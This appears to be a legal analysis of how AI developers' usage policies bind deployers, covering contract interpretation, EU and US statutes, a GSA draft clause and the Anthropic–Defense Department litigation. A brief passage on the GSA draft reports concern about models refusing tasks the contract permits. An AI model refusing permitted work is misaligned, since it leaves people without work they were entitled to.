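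The argument would be weaker if developers and deployers wrote a common usage policy together. Netto, Christudason and Kor, in *The Contra Proferentem Rule and Standard Forms of Construction Contracts*, distinguish forms that an industry group prepares to reflect both sides' interests from forms that represent one side and that the other can only accept or reject. Today's usage policies are one-sided.

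### "Neither party considered the drafter"

Anthropic tries to avoid the rule that ambiguous terms are read against their drafter. Clause M.6 of its commercial terms requires a court or arbitrator to construe the terms "mutually, with neither party considered the drafter". The usage policy is part of those terms, so the clause covers it too.

Parties can generally agree on how to read their contract. Stimmel Law's *Contract Ambiguity*, a guide to California's rules, notes that some contracts treat both sides as drafters, and presents the statutory rules as applying when a contract has no interpretation clause. A software firm that negotiated with Anthropic would find it hard to object to M.6.

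A firm that only clicked a button has two arguments. The first is that California's rule doesn't depend on who drafted the contract. The model jury instruction gives "the party that drafted the disputed words" and "the party that caused the uncertainty" as alternatives, so even if nobody counts as the drafter, Anthropic still caused the uncertainty. A European customer, whose contract is under Irish law, could similarly argue that Anthropic put the terms forward, whoever drafted them. The second argument is that applying M.6 would mean accepting something everyone knows is untrue, in the kind of contract where *Badie* gives the rule most force.

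Anthropic would answer that the word "mutually" shows what the parties intended, and that a customer cannot keep the rule by renaming it. An arbitrator would probably accept this argument against a business, though less confidently if the business had no chance to negotiate. No court seems to have considered such a clause in a dispute about an AI usage policy.

M.6 removes a tie-breaker that would favor the customer without adding one that favors Anthropic. The arbitrator must still find the better reading and can still decide that a ban is narrow.

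M.6 also provides that section titles are for convenience and "will not be interpreted", which could cause Anthropic trouble. The usage policy often puts the general ban in the title, such as "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", and follows it with a list that begins "This includes". A customer could argue that only the listed items bind it. That argument should fail, because "This" refers to nothing unless the title is part of the rule. M.6 further provides that "including" is not a limiting word, so the listed items are only examples.

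The lender is not a party to the commercial terms, so M.6 does not affect how a court reads the lender's own contract unless that contract adopts M.6. Attaching only the usage policy does not bring in M.6. Adopting all of Anthropic's commercial terms might, although the phrase "neither party" would then fit awkwardly, because Anthropic wrote it to refer to itself and its customer.

If the lender never agreed to the policy, M.6 could matter only indirectly. In a claim that the lender induced the software firm to break its contract, the court would have to read that contract, including M.6, to decide whether the firm was in breach.

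The same sentence could therefore be stricter on the software firm in one contract than in the other. In the firm's contract with Anthropic, M.6 may stop the firm from using contra proferentem, while in its contract with the lender, the lender can use the rule against the firm. The firm can avoid this by explaining in the lender's contract what a review involves. For example, the contract could require the reviewer to open the application, check the tool's reasons against it and write a sentence explaining the decision.

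### "Meaningfully review" and the clerk's three seconds

The clerk approved 200 denials in ten minutes, at three seconds each. The lender reads "review" to mean that a person looked at the recommendation and could have changed it. Anthropic sets no minimum time, and a trained clerk may see at once that an applicant has no income. The software firm reads "review" to mean that the person must consider the recommendation carefully enough to be able to disagree with it.

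The rest of the rule supports the firm. It also requires the reviewer to have authority to change the recommendation, so "meaningfully" must require something more. The reviewer must be qualified and remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the decision. Anthropic says it wants a qualified person to stay accountable for what the lender decides. A clerk reading 240 words a minute can read about twelve words in three seconds, enough for a name and a result.

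So the lender would lose under ordinary interpretation in England, California or Germany. "Meaningfully" is vague, but no reasonable reading of it covers ten minutes spent on 200 loan files, so contra proferentem does not arise.

The lender might do better by disputing the facts or the scope of the rule. If the clerk had studied the files the previous afternoon, the three seconds would cover only the final click. Anthropic would also not require review of any denials that followed from a fixed rule, such as refusing everyone under 18. The lender might also rely on Anthropic's exclusion for internal "research, summarization, or analysis" that is not the final recommendation. But the credit entry specifically covers creditworthiness assessments, and a court would normally apply the specific entry over the general exclusion.

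Now suppose the clerk spends 40 seconds on each file, reading a one-page summary and the tool's reasons without opening the application. The lender can point out that Anthropic requires a review of the "recommendation", which the clerk has read in full. The firm can reply that nobody can answer for a decision's accuracy after reading only what the model wrote about it.

Both readings are reasonable. The firm's is somewhat better, because a summary that misstates an applicant's income would get past every such review. An English court would probably adopt it and hold the lender in breach. A German court that thought the two readings evenly balanced would have to choose the lender's. A Californian court would also choose the lender's if it reached the tie-breaker, unless it let the firm rely on section 1864.

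In a dispute between Anthropic and the software firm, M.6 would probably leave the arbitrator to choose the better reading. The firm could then be in breach of its contract with Anthropic even though the lender had not breached its contract with the firm.

### Suggesting decisions to the police

Anthropic forbids using Claude to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes". Its examples include decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute and sentence.

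Suppose a police force uses Claude to read burglary reports. The software summarises each report, lists the evidence, such as fingerprints or camera footage, and scores how likely the police are to solve the case from one to ten. Officers usually open an investigation if the score is above six.

On the broad reading, all of this suggests decisions, because officers choose their cases by reading what Claude writes. On the narrow reading, Claude suggests a decision only when it recommends a particular action, so a score only describes the file and an officer decides what to do.

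Other parts of the policy rule out reading the prohibition as a ban on every police use. Anthropic allows "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts" unless the purpose is banned. It separately bans law enforcement applications that impair people's liberty or rights, which would be unnecessary if every police use were already banned. The summaries and lists of evidence are therefore probably acceptable.

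By contrast, the score's only purpose is to help officers pick which burglaries to investigate, and the decision to investigate is the first example on Anthropic's list. Under ordinary interpretation, the force is probably in breach. As with suggested arrests, giving an officer the final say doesn't change that.

The force could cite Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 policy, where Anthropic admitted that the exceptions in its earlier wording "occasionally made it difficult to understand" what it permitted. Anthropic also said the new wording changed nothing of substance and promised to keep supporting "appropriate back-office and analytical use cases". The announcement is not part of the contract, but an arbitrator might use it to interpret the policy. It is weaker evidence of what the November 2026 text means, because Anthropic wrote that text later. The force would still have to show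 that the score was analysis and not a suggestion.

If the arbitrator found both readings reasonable and M.6 did not exclude contra proferentem, the force could keep the score. It could not keep a "recommended for investigation" label, because that is a suggestion on any reading.

Read literally, the ban also covers a defence lawyer who uses Claude to help advise a client whether to plead guilty, because a plea is a decision in a criminal justice process. M.6 prevents the lawyer from arguing that the list of examples is complete. But every example is a decision that officials make about someone, whereas a defendant makes the plea. Anthropic also allows advice to an individual on "what to do in a specific legal matter", provided a qualified person reviews it. If the ban covered plea advice, that permission would have an unstated exception for criminal cases.

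The lawyer should win under ordinary interpretation. Contra proferentem would also favor the lawyer, so it would matter only if the arbitrator found the literal reading equally convincing.

### The surveillance ban and agreed fraud checks

Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to "target or track a person or their property" without consent by monitoring such things as location, online activity and associations. The prohibition also covers analysing data that someone has already collected. It does not cover "analysis or tracking that individuals have agreed to", and the first examples given are fraud detection and money-laundering checks on a financial account.

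Suppose the lender buys a second Claude-based tool, which compares borrowers' stated addresses with their login locations. Each borrower clicked to accept long loan terms, and one paragraph of those terms mentions monitoring for fraud.

A strict reading of "agreed to" would require each borrower to make a separate choice about monitoring, while a looser reading would accept agreement to the account terms as a whole. Anthropic's examples support the looser reading. The consumer app example refers to a user who has "opted in", but the financial account example uses only "agreed". Few people separately choose money-laundering checks, so the financial example would cover almost nothing on the strict reading. The lender probably complies, at least if its terms describe the monitoring clearly.

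A European lender may have more trouble meeting Anthropic's exception. European data protection law allows companies to use personal data on several grounds, and lenders often rely on their legitimate interest in preventing fraud instead of on consent. Such a lender might disclose the monitoring in a privacy notice, which informs borrowers without asking them to agree. The checks could then be lawful but outside the exception.

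The lender would argue that a borrower who reads the notice and then opens an account has agreed. The software firm would answer that reading a notice is not the same as agreeing to it. The firm's reading fits the words better, though the lender's fits the purpose of letting ordinary fraud checks continue. If a court found the two readings evenly balanced, contra proferentem would favour the lender, because doubt about an exception would count against the party that supplied it, here the software firm. The lender can avoid the argument by moving one sentence from the notice into the terms that borrowers accept.

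People who are not customers raise a different problem. Suppose the tool detects that several borrowers send money to the same man, who has no account with the lender and has agreed to nothing. The lender could say that it is tracking its borrowers' accounts and that he merely appears in them, while a critic would say that it is analysing his associations.

A court could reasonably accept the lender's reading as long as the man appears only as a name in the borrowers' records, since money-laundering checks have to cover where money goes. If the court had real doubt, contra proferentem would lead to the same result. But if the tool opened a file on him and began searching his social media accounts, the lender would be tracking a person without his consent. Contra proferentem could not help the lender then, because the exception covers only people who have agreed.

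### Vague bans, precise bans and safety

Contra proferentem can weaken a vague ban, because a court with real doubt about its meaning must adopt the reading that favors the deployer. This gives developers a reason to write precisely, which is partly good for safety. A software firm can design a screen that makes a clerk open the application and record a reason, but it can't program a screen to enforce a word like "meaningfully". Developers can also fix unclear wording fairly easily, because they already revise their policies.

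Precise rules, however, are easier to evade. Suppose Anthropic replaced "meaningfully" with a minimum of two minutes per file. Reviewing the 200 denials would then take at least six hours and 40 minutes, but the clerk could leave each file open on the screen while doing something else. An expert who spotted a forged payslip in 90 seconds, meanwhile, would break the rule.

A precise list can also leave things out. Anthropic's credit entry covers granting, refusing, changing and closing loans, but does not mention payment holidays. If a borrower who has lost a job asks to pause repayments for three months and the tool recommends refusing, the lender has a good argument that it needs no reviewer. M.6 does not fill the gap, because Anthropic presents its high-risk areas as a complete list.

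Anthropic could keep the general word and add examples of what fails to meet it, such as approving recommendations in bulk. The examples would remove doubt in common cases, and the general word would still cover evasions nobody had thought of.

The rule also raises a problem of fairness to outsiders. It makes a party bear the risk of its own unclear wording, but a narrow reading of the review duty does little harm to Anthropic and the software firm. It harms the loan applicants whose files nobody reads, and they had no part in the contract. American courts could take the applicants into account under section 207 of the Restatement, which tells them generally to prefer the reasonable meaning that serves the public interest. The software firm could cite that section against the lender's reliance on section 206. If a court had to choose, the applicants' interest would be a good reason to prefer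 the stricter reading, especially when the lender could have asked what the phrase meant before signing.

The rule has less effect when a developer only wants to stop the conduct. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that a User is breaking the policy, so it might suspend the software firm over the 40-second reviews based on a reading that an arbitrator later rejects. To win damages from the lender, however, the software firm would have to prove that the lender had actually broken its promise.

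## Statutes and public buyers' terms that change the result

Suppose a court decides that the lender promised to review its loan denials and that the clerk's three-second reviews broke the promise. The lender could still avoid liability if a statute made the promise unenforceable. Many countries restrict unfair contract terms, but most of their rules protect only consumers or apply only to terms that limit a company's liability. Those rules don't cover the review requirement, which puts a duty on a business customer.

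### Unfair terms between businesses

Under section 3 of the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that deals on its own written standard terms can rely on some kinds of term only if they are reasonable. These include terms that limit its liability for breaking the contract, and terms that entitle it to do nothing, or something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. The section therefore doesn't control terms that set out what the customer has to do. In *Paragon Finance v Nash*, borrowers tried to use it against their lender's power to raise interest rates, but the Court of Appeal held that setting the rate was not part of the lender's own performance. A lender that used the section to challenge the review rule would fail for the same reason.

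Section 3 could affect the software firm's right to suspend the tool. The model clause described earlier allows suspension if the lender breaches the usage policy or if Anthropic suspends the firm, and in either case the firm would be claiming a right to provide nothing. Suspending a lender for its own breach is easier to justify than suspending it because Anthropic cut off the firm over a different customer. In the second case, the firm could still point out that it cannot supply the tool without Claude and that the lender knew this when it signed. If the firm also kept charging the lender during the suspension, a court might well find that unreasonable.

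The Act would not help the firm against Anthropic. Anthropic's British customers contract under Irish law, which has no general equivalent of section 3 for business contracts. An English court can ignore a choice of foreign law that a company imposed mainly to avoid the Act, but Anthropic has another obvious reason to choose Irish law, because its seller for the region is an Irish company. The Act also exempts contracts so far as they create, transfer or end intellectual property rights, which weakens any argument under it against the restrictions in an open-weight model's licence.

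German courts can review standard terms between businesses more broadly. Under section 307 of the German Civil Code, a standard term is void if it puts the customer at an unreasonable disadvantage contrary to good faith. The review rule would probably be upheld, since a lender can comply with it at modest cost and already has reasons to want accurate decisions. A clause binding a German lender to every future version of Anthropic's policy would be more likely to be void.

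Article 13 of the EU's Data Act also protects businesses, but only against unfair terms about data access and use, or about liability and remedies for breaking data obligations. Such a term does not bind a business if another business unilaterally imposed it. The customer must have tried to negotiate the term and failed, and the supplier must then prove that it did not impose the term. The article could apply if the software firm reserved a right to reuse the lender's loan files for its own purposes, but it does not govern whether a clerk reads those files.

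An AI start-up might try to use article 13 of the Data Act to challenge a ban on training competing models with a developer's outputs, since the ban concerns the use of data. However, the Act's recitals limit the fairness test to the parts of a contract that deal with making data available, a description that fits sharing a dataset better than buying access to a model.

Consumers have stronger protection. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 and EU Directive 93/13, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations at the consumer's expense. Someone who pays for Claude for personal use might challenge a term that lets Anthropic close the account without giving a reason or a refund. A ban on using Claude for scams would survive such a challenge, because a fair contract wouldn't allow scams either. The lender's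 rejected applicants are consumers too, but their agreements with the lender don't contain the usage policy, so these rules don't help them enforce it.

In California, a court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term or strike it out and keep the rest of the contract. The customer must show some unfairness in how the contract was made, such as surprise or no chance to negotiate, and some unfairness in the term itself. The more the customer shows of one, the less the court requires of the other. Businesses can use the doctrine too, as in *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), where a farming company that had bought a tomato-sorting machine defeated a disclaimer of warranties and an exclusion of damages in the seller's printed form.

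A software firm that clicked to accept Anthropic's terms could show that it had no chance to negotiate, but it would struggle to meet the second requirement, because a duty to have someone check loan denials has an obvious purpose and applies equally to every customer. As under the English rule on onerous terms, the firm would have a better chance of challenging the clause that removes a customer's indemnity.

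### Human review as a legal duty

The lender may have to involve a person in its decisions even if its contract for the loan tool mentions no usage policy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a loan is a standard example. A lender can make such decisions only on limited grounds, and it must let the applicant put their case, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

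These rules can apply even when a person makes the final decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a score a German credit agency produced for lenders was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A clerk who denies 200 loans in ten minutes because a tool recommended it is drawing strongly on the tool.

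British law now gives lenders more freedom. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, but generally permits such decisions if the lender tells applicants about them and lets them object. A British lender could thus lawfully deny loans automatically and have a person review only the cases of applicants who complain. That would still break Anthropic's policy if the lender had agreed to it, because Anthropic requires human review before the lender acts on the AI's recommendation.

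The lender owes these legal duties to its applicants and answers to regulators for them. Anthropic gains no claim from them, so they cannot substitute for a usage policy that the contract left out.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation, including the "acceptable use policies applicable", to firms that build those models into their own systems. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which includes a standard form for providing a link to the policy, a copy of it, or a statement that none exists. Signatories also commit to answering further questions from these firms, in most cases within 14 days.

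This makes it much harder for the software firm to say that it did not know about Anthropic's policy, but it does not make the policy a contract. The documentation also goes only to the software firm. The lender uses a finished system and is not building one, so this part of the Act does not require Anthropic to send the lender anything.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude from this exemption licences with conditions that depend on the number of users. Llama therefore probably does not qualify, because Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. A software firm that builds on Llama in Europe should be able to ask for the documentation.

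Breaching the usage policy does not by itself make the deployer legally responsible for the system. Under article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes over the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The Act lists assessing an individual's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

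So if the lender rushes its reviews while using a tool sold for assessing loans, the software firm remains the provider. But suppose the firm had sold a tool for summarising customer emails, and the lender began feeding it loan applications and following its advice on whom to refuse. The lender would have created a high-risk system and become its provider, whether or not it had agreed to any policy.

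The original provider, whether a developer or a software firm, must normally help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A ban on credit decisions in the email tool's terms could therefore exempt the firm from handing over documents, even if the ban never became part of the lender's contract.

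The Act could give the review rule legal force in another way. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the software firm copied Anthropic's review rule into its instructions for the loan tool, a lender that ignored the rule would breach the Act as well as its contract. These duties have not taken effect yet, but a lender signing a multi-year contract should expect them.

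### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to put a particular restriction into their contracts. It covers companies whose generative AI systems are publicly available in the state and have more than a million monthly users. These companies must build hidden markers into the images, video and audio their systems produce, so that people can trace the content to AI. The legislature set the start date at 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved it to 2 August 2026.

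When such a developer licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system able to add the markers. If the developer learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add them, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Government lawyers, including the state's attorney general, can sue a licensee that keeps using it.

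A developer can normally overlook a breach of its usage policy, but overlooking this one would break the law. The Act also directly requires the licensee to stop, so nobody has to prove that the licensee read or accepted a particular policy. But the Act doesn't expressly require the licensee to pass the restriction on to its own customers, and a business that only uses a licensee's finished app may not be a licensee at all.

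From January 2027, AB 853 also bars websites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly hosting systems that do not add the markers. This could cover altered copies of open-weight models, which a developer's licence often fails to control in practice.

The loan tool produces only text, so the Act does not affect it. If the software firm added a feature that generated video advertisements for loans, it would have to check whether its contract with the video model's developer contained the required term.

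### The US government's proposed clause

A large customer can change a usage policy by insisting on its own terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other US agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026 it released a draft clause for its AI contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have prevailed over any conflicting supplier policies or commercial terms. An agency that had accepted Anthropic's usage policy through the reseller Carahsoft could therefore have ignored any ban in that policy on lawful conduct.

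GSA also drafted a rule about refusals, since a model can decline a task that the contract permits. The draft would have barred systems from refusing to produce an output because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but it would not have required anyone to retrain a model. Agencies and suppliers could have revised these paragraphs in individual orders, so an agency could still have agreed to a restriction it was content with.

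GSA's draft had a privity problem because it placed duties on a "Service Provider", which it defined as a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system but is not a party to the contract. GSA could hold only the contractor responsible for such a company's compliance, and the draft did that too.

If a federal agency had bought the loan tool on these terms, the software firm would have promised that the agency could use it for any lawful purpose, while the firm's own contract with Anthropic still required every user to follow the usage policy. If the agency had then denied loans without reviewing them, the firm would have had no claim against the agency, but Anthropic could have suspended the firm. To avoid this, the firm would have had to negotiate an exception with Anthropic before it bid.

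GSA published a narrower version in June after industry objected. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the two drafts.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except where the model is part of a common commercial product or incidental to the main purchase |
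| Government's right to use the system | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract, using the system's commercially available features |
| Other companies in the chain | The contractor answers for them | The contractor must include a specific clause for each of four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider |
| Foreign models | Forbidden | Contractors must make the greatest possible use of models from companies under US control |

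The narrower licence leaves more room for usage policies, because a supplier could write the contract's permitted purposes to match the developer's rules. The agency would then have no general right to go beyond them.

Unlike a usage policy, the new companion clauses pass terms from the customer up to the developer. If the agency bought the loan tool and it ran on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic would be the developer and Amazon the operator, and the software firm would probably fill the other two roles. The firm would need Anthropic and Amazon to accept GSA's clauses. A small firm that bought access by clicking a button lacks the bargaining power to demand that.

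The problem is worse for open-weight models, because the firm may have downloaded the weights without dealing with the developer. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the obligations for open-weight developers unworkable.

Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expects the final clause to apply across GSA's government-wide contracts. The comment period closed on 3 August, and GSA does not appear to have adopted a final version since. It could do so through formal rulemaking, a "deviation" from its existing contract rules, or both, according to Parker Poe (2026).

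### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic for similar freedom in a dispute that reached the courts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts.

The department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Those companies had agreed to a usage policy looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the department used the model. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit".

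For this work, the department was in much the same position as the lender, because the intermediaries had accepted the policy. An internal department memo likewise referred to the terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". Whether the department itself had promised to follow the policy would depend on its contracts with those companies. (It also had a direct agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, from July 2025.)

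In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but not the two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

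The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The department relied on two statutes that allow it to exclude suppliers from sensitive systems, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

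In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of an "adversary" under the statute, which concerned the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied Anthropic a fair process. She relied partly on an email that a senior department official sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She held that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

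A week later, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the department still treated Anthropic as designated. It could do so because the second designation, under a broader 2018 procurement law, remained in force. Anthropic had challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against it two to one on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the department can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

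The judges disagreed about what counts as a risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good motives. Anthropic could do this by training each new version of Claude to behave differently. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deliberate subversion and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

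The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Lin thought it was retaliating against Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". If the majority is right, the First Amendment gives a developer little protection when the government excludes it for insisting on a usage restriction.

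Further rulings are likely in both cases. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Judge Lin's decision. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

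### What the rulings decide about usage policies

Neither court decided whether the two limits bound the department, what they meant or whether anyone had broken them. Both cases concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, not notice, incorporation or privity, so a private deployer cannot cite them as a reason to ignore a usage policy it accepted.

Both courts accepted that a customer can refuse a developer's terms and buy elsewhere. Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. Likewise, the lender can reject the review rule before signing and look for a supplier whose model comes without one.

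The government also has a power that the lender lacks. While the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the department can exclude a developer that refuses a term from the department's own systems and from its contractors' defence work. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the department's demands or risk the same treatment. Developers that want defence contracts may therefore agree to wider uses than their public policies allow, so those policies would be a poor guide to what the government may do with the model.

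A software firm that sells to both banks and the military can keep running its loan tool on Claude for a lender that has no defence business, but it cannot use Claude in its work for the Defense Department, even if it fully complies with Anthropic's usage policy.

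## What a breach costs each party in the chain

A company that breaks a usage policy is far more likely to lose access to the model than to be sued. In July 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued one of its users. This was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over its own system's output, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. By then xAI had suspended more than 52,000 accounts.

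In the loan example, the lender's clerk caused the problem, but most of the consequences fall first on the software firm because it holds the contract with Anthropic.

### Questions and suspension

Anthropic would probably start by asking the firm questions, because it can't see how long the clerk spends on each file. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance. The firm can describe its software, but only the lender knows how its clerk works. Unless the lender's contract lets the firm demand records of the clerk's work, the firm may have to answer that it doesn't know.

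Anthropic can then suspend some or all of the firm's access if it reasonably believes the lender is breaking the policy. It needs no contract with the lender, because the firm is its customer, and it doesn't have to warn the firm beforehand. It promises only reasonable efforts to send written notice and to restore access after the firm fixes the problem. The firm might be able to do that quickly, for example by removing the button that lets a clerk confirm a denial without opening the file.

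Until then, the firm bears its own losses. Anthropic disclaims liability for any "Service Suspension", defined as a suspension on one of the listed grounds. A firm that lost access over a baseless suspicion could argue that this was not a Service Suspension, so the disclaimer did not apply. Even if it won, the contract's general limits would prevent it from recovering lost profits and cap recovery for its other losses at a year's fees.

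The lender loses the tool whether or not it agreed to the policy. The firm's other customers lose it too, though they did nothing wrong, and they may be entitled to refunds or damages if their contracts don't allow for a suspension. The lender might also have a claim. If its contract never mentioned the policy, the lender broke no promise by rushing its reviews, and it could complain that the firm had stopped supplying the tool. The firm would reply that the lender had caused the outage, but it would be easier for the firm to rely on a suspension clause.

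The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement allows a narrower response. OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend the offending end user's account, and can suspend it itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. It can also suspend the customer for breaking the agreement or OpenAI's policies. The customer promises not to "permit" end users to break those policies, so a firm that knew nothing about the three-second reviews could argue that it hadn't permitted them. OpenAI would reply that the customer is also responsible for everything people do through its application. The firm couldn't make its argument under Anthropic's wording, because a User's breach is enough.

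### Termination

Anthropic can end the contract for a material breach on 30 days' notice, unless the customer cures the breach within that time. The chance to cure gives customers little security, because Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without a reason.

Under the May 2025 OpenAI text, OpenAI can end the agreement only for a material breach that the customer has left uncured for 30 days, or in a few special cases such as insolvency. But termination can cost the customer more, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due immediately unless the customer ends the agreement for cause. A firm that had committed to spend $400,000 and had paid $240,000 would owe another $160,000 for a model it could no longer use.

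### Losing the developer's copyright indemnity

A customer that breaks the policy can also lose its copyright indemnity, which Anthropic limits to paid use "in accordance with these Terms". Suppose the loan tool writes letters explaining why the lender refused applicants, and a publisher sues the software firm because the letters copy the publisher's templates. If the firm has broken the policy, it might have to face the claim without that indemnity.

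Anthropic could argue that any breach of the policy ends this protection. The better reading, which favors the firm, is that only the use the publisher complains about has to comply. A separate clause removes the protection "to the extent" that a claim arises from the customer's own breach, and that clause would be almost redundant if any breach ended the protection. The clerk's rushed reviews should therefore not matter if the publisher is suing over letters that the tool wrote for a different lender.

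The letters to the clerk's 200 applicants are a harder case. The lender broke the policy by using those recommendations without a proper review, but a slower review would not have made the letters any less like the publisher's templates. The firm would argue that the breach matters only if it is related to the copying. Anthropic would argue that its promise never covered this use.

No court seems to have decided this point for an AI developer's indemnity. An English court would probably side with Anthropic, because the words "in accordance with these Terms" set the limits of the cover, as the insurer's exclusion did in *Impact Funding*. American courts tend to read exclusions in insurance policies narrowly, and the firm could argue for the same rule in a California arbitration. But Anthropic sells software, not insurance, and its contract also includes a clause meant to prevent unclear terms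 from being read against the drafter.

OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 are more specific. The indemnity for API output doesn't apply if the customer or its end users ignored any "relevant citation, filtering or safety features or restrictions". The word "relevant" helps the firm, because a rule about reviewing loans, for example, has nothing to do with copying. A more worrying exclusion removes the indemnity if the customer combined the output with products that OpenAI did not provide. Nearly every firm that builds on the API does this, so a court would look for a narrower meaning, such as one that covers only combinations that caused the infringement.

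Anthropic's indemnity protects the software firm and its staff but not the firm's Users, so it never covered the lender. The lender has only whatever protection the software firm promised. If the firm gave its customers a copyright indemnity, expecting Anthropic to back it, the firm could have to cover their losses as well as its own.

### Paying for a claim against the developer

Rejected applicants would normally sue the lender, which made the decisions. They might also sue Anthropic, especially if the lender was insolvent or the applicants thought the model had treated them unfairly. Suppose they win $3 million from Anthropic over the lender's unreviewed denials, and the software firm has paid Anthropic $240,000 in fees over the previous 12 months.

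If Anthropic had only an ordinary claim for damages against the firm, it could recover at most $240,000, because the liability cap protects both sides. But the cap doesn't apply to the firm's duty to cover third parties' claims over its Users' breaches, so the firm owes the full $3 million, or twelve and a half years of fees, plus legal costs.

The firm would then turn to the lender. If the lender promised the firm that it would follow the policy, the firm can sue for breach of that promise. But if their contract caps the lender's liability at $500,000, the firm is left with a loss of $2.5 million. The firm could lose even more if the contract also excludes "indirect" losses, because the lender would argue that a bill from a company it has never dealt with is indirect.

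If the lender's contract never included the policy, the firm cannot sue the lender for breaching it and loses the whole $3 million, though it might still have a claim if the lender had made another relevant promise, such as to obey lending law.

| Situation | Firm pays Anthropic | Lender pays firm | Firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages claim only; lender promised to follow the policy | $240,000 | $240,000 | None |
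| Indemnity applies; lender promised to follow the policy, with a $500,000 cap | $3 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| As above, but Anthropic's own violation of law accounts for half the award | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Indemnity applies; lender's contract never included the policy | $3 million | Nothing | $3 million |
| Indemnity applies; lender gave the firm a matching indemnity without a cap | $3 million | $3 million | None |

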